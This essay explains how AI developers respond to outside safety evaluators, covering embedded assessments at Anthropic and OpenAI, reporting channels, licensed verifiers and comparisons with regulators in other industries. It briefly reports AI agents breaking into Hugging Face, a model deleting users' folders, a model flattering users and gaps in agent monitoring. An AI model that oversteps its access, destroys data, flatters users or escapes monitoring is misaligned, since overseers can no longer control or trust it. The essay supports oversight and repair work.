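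The standard report would have helped with GAO's covert tests of four chatbots, because the developers would have privately received the prompts that GAO left out of its public report.

Developers have since adopted parts of the idea, whether or not the proposal prompted them. Under its security vulnerability policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It sends AI safety problems to separate channels. According to SecurityBrief US, one of these is a public channel for failures in a model's behaviour, which ordinary bug bounties tend to leave out.

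An acknowledgement within three days is useful, but it doesn't commit a company to fixing the problem. In its vulnerability policy, OpenAI promises updates when there is "noteworthy information to share" and asks researchers to keep the details confidential while it works on a fix. Without an end date, such a request removes the pressure that made Project Zero's 90-day deadline effective. A researcher could comply for a year while the problem remained unfixed.

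Separate channels can also leave gaps. When GPT-5.6 deleted people's personal folders, no attacker was involved and the model gave no forbidden answer, so a user could reasonably have been unsure whether to report a vulnerability, a safety issue or an ordinary bug. Developers could avoid this by accepting any report through any channel and sorting the reports internally. They would still have to handle many reports, since anyone can use another model to produce hundreds of slightly different jailbreaks in an afternoon. A good standard form would let engineers group such reports by cause.

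The promise of legal protection may be the hardest part to extend to outsiders. A developer can easily protect an evaluator it has vetted, but it can't easily distinguish a stranger testing its systems from a criminal until the stranger reports the findings. Rules specifying in advance which tests are acceptable would help both sides, although they would protect only the kinds of testing anticipated when the rules were written.

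### What did the first embedded assessments repair?

An evaluator who works inside a company can find faults that no outsider would know to look for. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, reports that METR found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

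METR found a bug that had left some of Anthropic's agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Like CAISI's findings, this was a fault in ordinary software. Anthropic also acted quickly on some other serious findings. But METR's public report described no procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to repair something, so the speed depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

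The next such visit was to OpenAI in July and August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions about their drafts. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

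It is hard to credit any particular repair to those six days, because the two groups were there to explain what the agents had done, and OpenAI would have had to tighten its isolation and monitoring after such a break-in anyway. The groups' later review of OpenAI's monitoring more clearly led to repairs, the patches that they had not yet verified in October.

Charnock and colleagues propose a more formal process, in which evaluators would give their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report listing the recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company would publish a follow-up with a plan and timeline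 for the recommendations it accepts, reasons for declining the others, and regular updates.

Fewer findings would disappear if someone were responsible for each one and the public could see a list of those still open, much like the list kept by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Ideally, the evaluators would stay at the company continuously so that they could test each repair and check later that it still worked. If they left after three weeks, they might not discover until their next visit that nobody had acted on their findings.

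The senior employee could still be powerless. A safety officer who has to ask the head of product to delay a launch is in much the same position as the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. Appealing to the board helps only if the board is independent enough to overrule management. Charnock and colleagues don't specify how serious a finding must be before it goes to the board. They would eventually like the worst unresolved cases to go to a government body, but concede that developers may not volunteer for this.

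Quarterly reports may also be too slow for models that OpenAI replaces within three months. A shared list of open findings that both sides update every week, with a public version each quarter, would suit the pace of releases better.

### Have Anthropic and OpenAI kept their pledges?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The table compares three of the agreements that followed.

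| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

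Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator. On 15 October, about a month after the pledge, it announced that METR's team had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This right became relevant within weeks, when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative in its assessment of AI research at the company.

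Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of the three tiers described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

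Anthropic's agreement with Accenture raises a different problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The article also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI has not yet kept its promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. But in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that this study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

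Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can say when OpenAI has refused.

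These limits matter more for following up findings than for making them. An evaluator can discover a weakness by testing a model, but usually has to ask the engineer who wanted to fix it why nobody has. That engineer may well hesitate to answer after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that all three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

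OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and Transluce and OpenAI already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. These are fair reasons to start with pilots, but Altman did not promise a pilot.

A company could keep its pledge in full and still leave every finding unresolved, because the pledges concern what evaluators may see and publish. For example, Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets Transluce take disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, so people with authority over safety will know about them. But the published terms set no deadline for a response.

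*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix findings before publication. Project Zero also gives vendors time to fix flaws, but it publishes those still unfixed at the deadline. An assessor's report could add similar pressure by stating, for each finding, when OpenAI learned of it and whether it had dealt with it by the publication date.

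Of the four assessments, Goodfire's is the closest to repair work. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer during training. This may well fix more problems than the other three assessments, because the people who receive the findings can change the model the same week. The arrangement also makes Goodfire more like a contractor than an auditor, which is how thezvi describes it.

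### Licensed bodies that retest new versions

In an embedded assessment, the developer chooses the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues worry that outsiders who work on a company's terms will come to serve mainly its needs. They propose that a public authority license independent verification organisations instead.

Under this proposal, each finding comes with a record of what the organisation examined. The record covers the version of the system, its permitted uses, the tools and data that affect its results, the safeguards in place and anything the review left out. A new version needs a fresh assessment, but some uses don't need one. For example, the same model might need an assessment when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when it drafts emails.

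A record of each finding, correction and retest would make follow-up much easier. Suppose a verifier finds that version 1 of a hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, and the developer releases version 2 with a correction. If the developer has to submit a description of the change, the verifier can rerun the original test, try some new cases and add the results to the same record. Six months later, an employer could see that version 1 had the fault, that version 2 passed the retest and that nobody has tested version 3.

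Retesting could become a serious problem. A developer that updates a model every two weeks would need 26 reassessments a year, and verifying 20 uses each time would take 520 checks. Verifiers would have to rely on automatic tests for small updates and save thorough reviews for major ones. Someone would have to decide which updates are major, but the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users looked minor beforehand.

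The word "audited" can describe very different amounts of scrutiny, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, while the highest involves continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. These levels would let a customer distinguish a two-week review from a year of inspections.

These levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, so a high-level audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. The scale would be more useful for repairs if each audit report also listed how many earlier findings the company had closed and who had retested them. Those numbers would be more trustworthy at higher levels, because an auditor with continuous access can check whether a fix is still in place after the report comes out.

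### What inspectors in other industries can do

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. The table gives an American example from each industry. The details about who is on site in meat plants, nuclear plants and banks come from Charnock and colleagues.

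| Industry | Who inspects | What can follow a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | A federal inspector, who must be present when a plant slaughters animals for human food | The inspector withholds approval, and the plant can't sell the meat |
| Drugs | The Food and Drug Administration, sometimes without notice | The company has 15 business days to reply if it wants its answer considered before a possible warning letter |
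| Energy | At least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant | The regulator can order the plant to shut down |
| Transport | The National Transportation Safety Board, after accidents | The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer recommendations made to it, but can decline them |
| Finance | Examiners with a continuous presence at banks with over $500 billion in assets | Examiners can keep a problem open until they have checked the bank's correction |

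In all five industries, inspectors can enter without an invitation. A nuclear plant's operator cannot replace its resident inspectors with friendlier ones if it dislikes a report. Most AI evaluators have neither a right of entry nor any power to impose consequences. Embedded assessments give them some access but not that power.

Lawmakers could require AI developers to answer outside findings without giving anyone the power to stop a model from being released or used. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't enforce its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation has to answer them in writing by a fixed deadline. A similar rule for AI developers would cost little, and the EU already has one for large online platforms.

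A meat inspector can measure a temperature and compare it with a known safe value, whereas UK AISI considers the science too immature to certify an AI model as safe. AI developers also replace their main products every few months, which banks don't do. These differences limit the comparison and are good reasons to be careful about copying regulators' power to approve or forbid. They are weaker reasons against copying the duty to answer findings, since a developer can say what it has done about a finding even when nobody knows how safe the whole model is.

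### Advice, deadlines and access

Evaluators who help repair a problem may later have to judge their own advice. Suppose METR recommends a change to a company's monitoring, the company makes it, and METR retests the system. A poor result would show that METR's idea had failed, so METR would have a reason to judge the system leniently. US law forbids accounting firms from designing financial information systems for the companies they audit, partly for this reason.

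A strict ban on advice from evaluators would waste scarce knowledge. After three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring system, METR's evaluator probably understood some of its weaknesses better than most of Anthropic's staff. A better rule would let evaluators advise freely but have somebody else do the final retest. The retester could be another organisation or, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for protecting independence more generally, the evaluator's coworkers who don't work inside the developer. Evaluators can also specify a result without prescribing a method, for example that the monitor should catch 95% of hidden actions in a fresh set of tests.

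Another worry is that deadlines could lead a developer to add a filter instead of retraining the model, which takes much longer. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 harmful actions a day. The developer can take 5 days to release a filter that stops 90% of them, or 60 days to retrain the model and remove the fault completely.

| Response | Harmful actions in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining only | 60,000 |
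| Filter only | 41,000 |
| Filter, then retraining | 10,500 |

In this invented case, the filter alone does more good in the first year than waiting for the repair, so a deadline that encourages quick mitigations is useful. But everyone may then treat the finding as closed. To prevent this, an evaluator could set one date for reducing the harm and another for repairing the cause, and list the finding as "mitigated" until the model passes a retest without the filter. Some faults have no known repair, and the developer should then be able to say so and explain how it will keep the mitigation working.

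The objection about access is harder to answer. Evaluators need a company's consent for almost everything they do inside it, and a company that dislikes their questions can decline to renew the agreement. Publishing the agreement's terms makes this more embarrassing for the company. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved and declined. Using several evaluators also helps, because the others could ask why a company dropped one. But neither measure would stop a company that was willing to accept the criticism.

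Voluntary access also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage, because an evaluator's notes can become evidence in a lawsuit. A court ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. AI developers also face lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer that invites evaluators in may give its opponents a detailed list of known faults, while a competitor that keeps them out has no such list.

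For now, a company that admits outside evaluators and acts on their findings takes a legal risk that its competitors can avoid. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but can't override a court order. Lawmakers could remove the disadvantage by requiring every large developer to admit evaluators on similar terms, which Illinois will partly do when its yearly audits begin in 2028.
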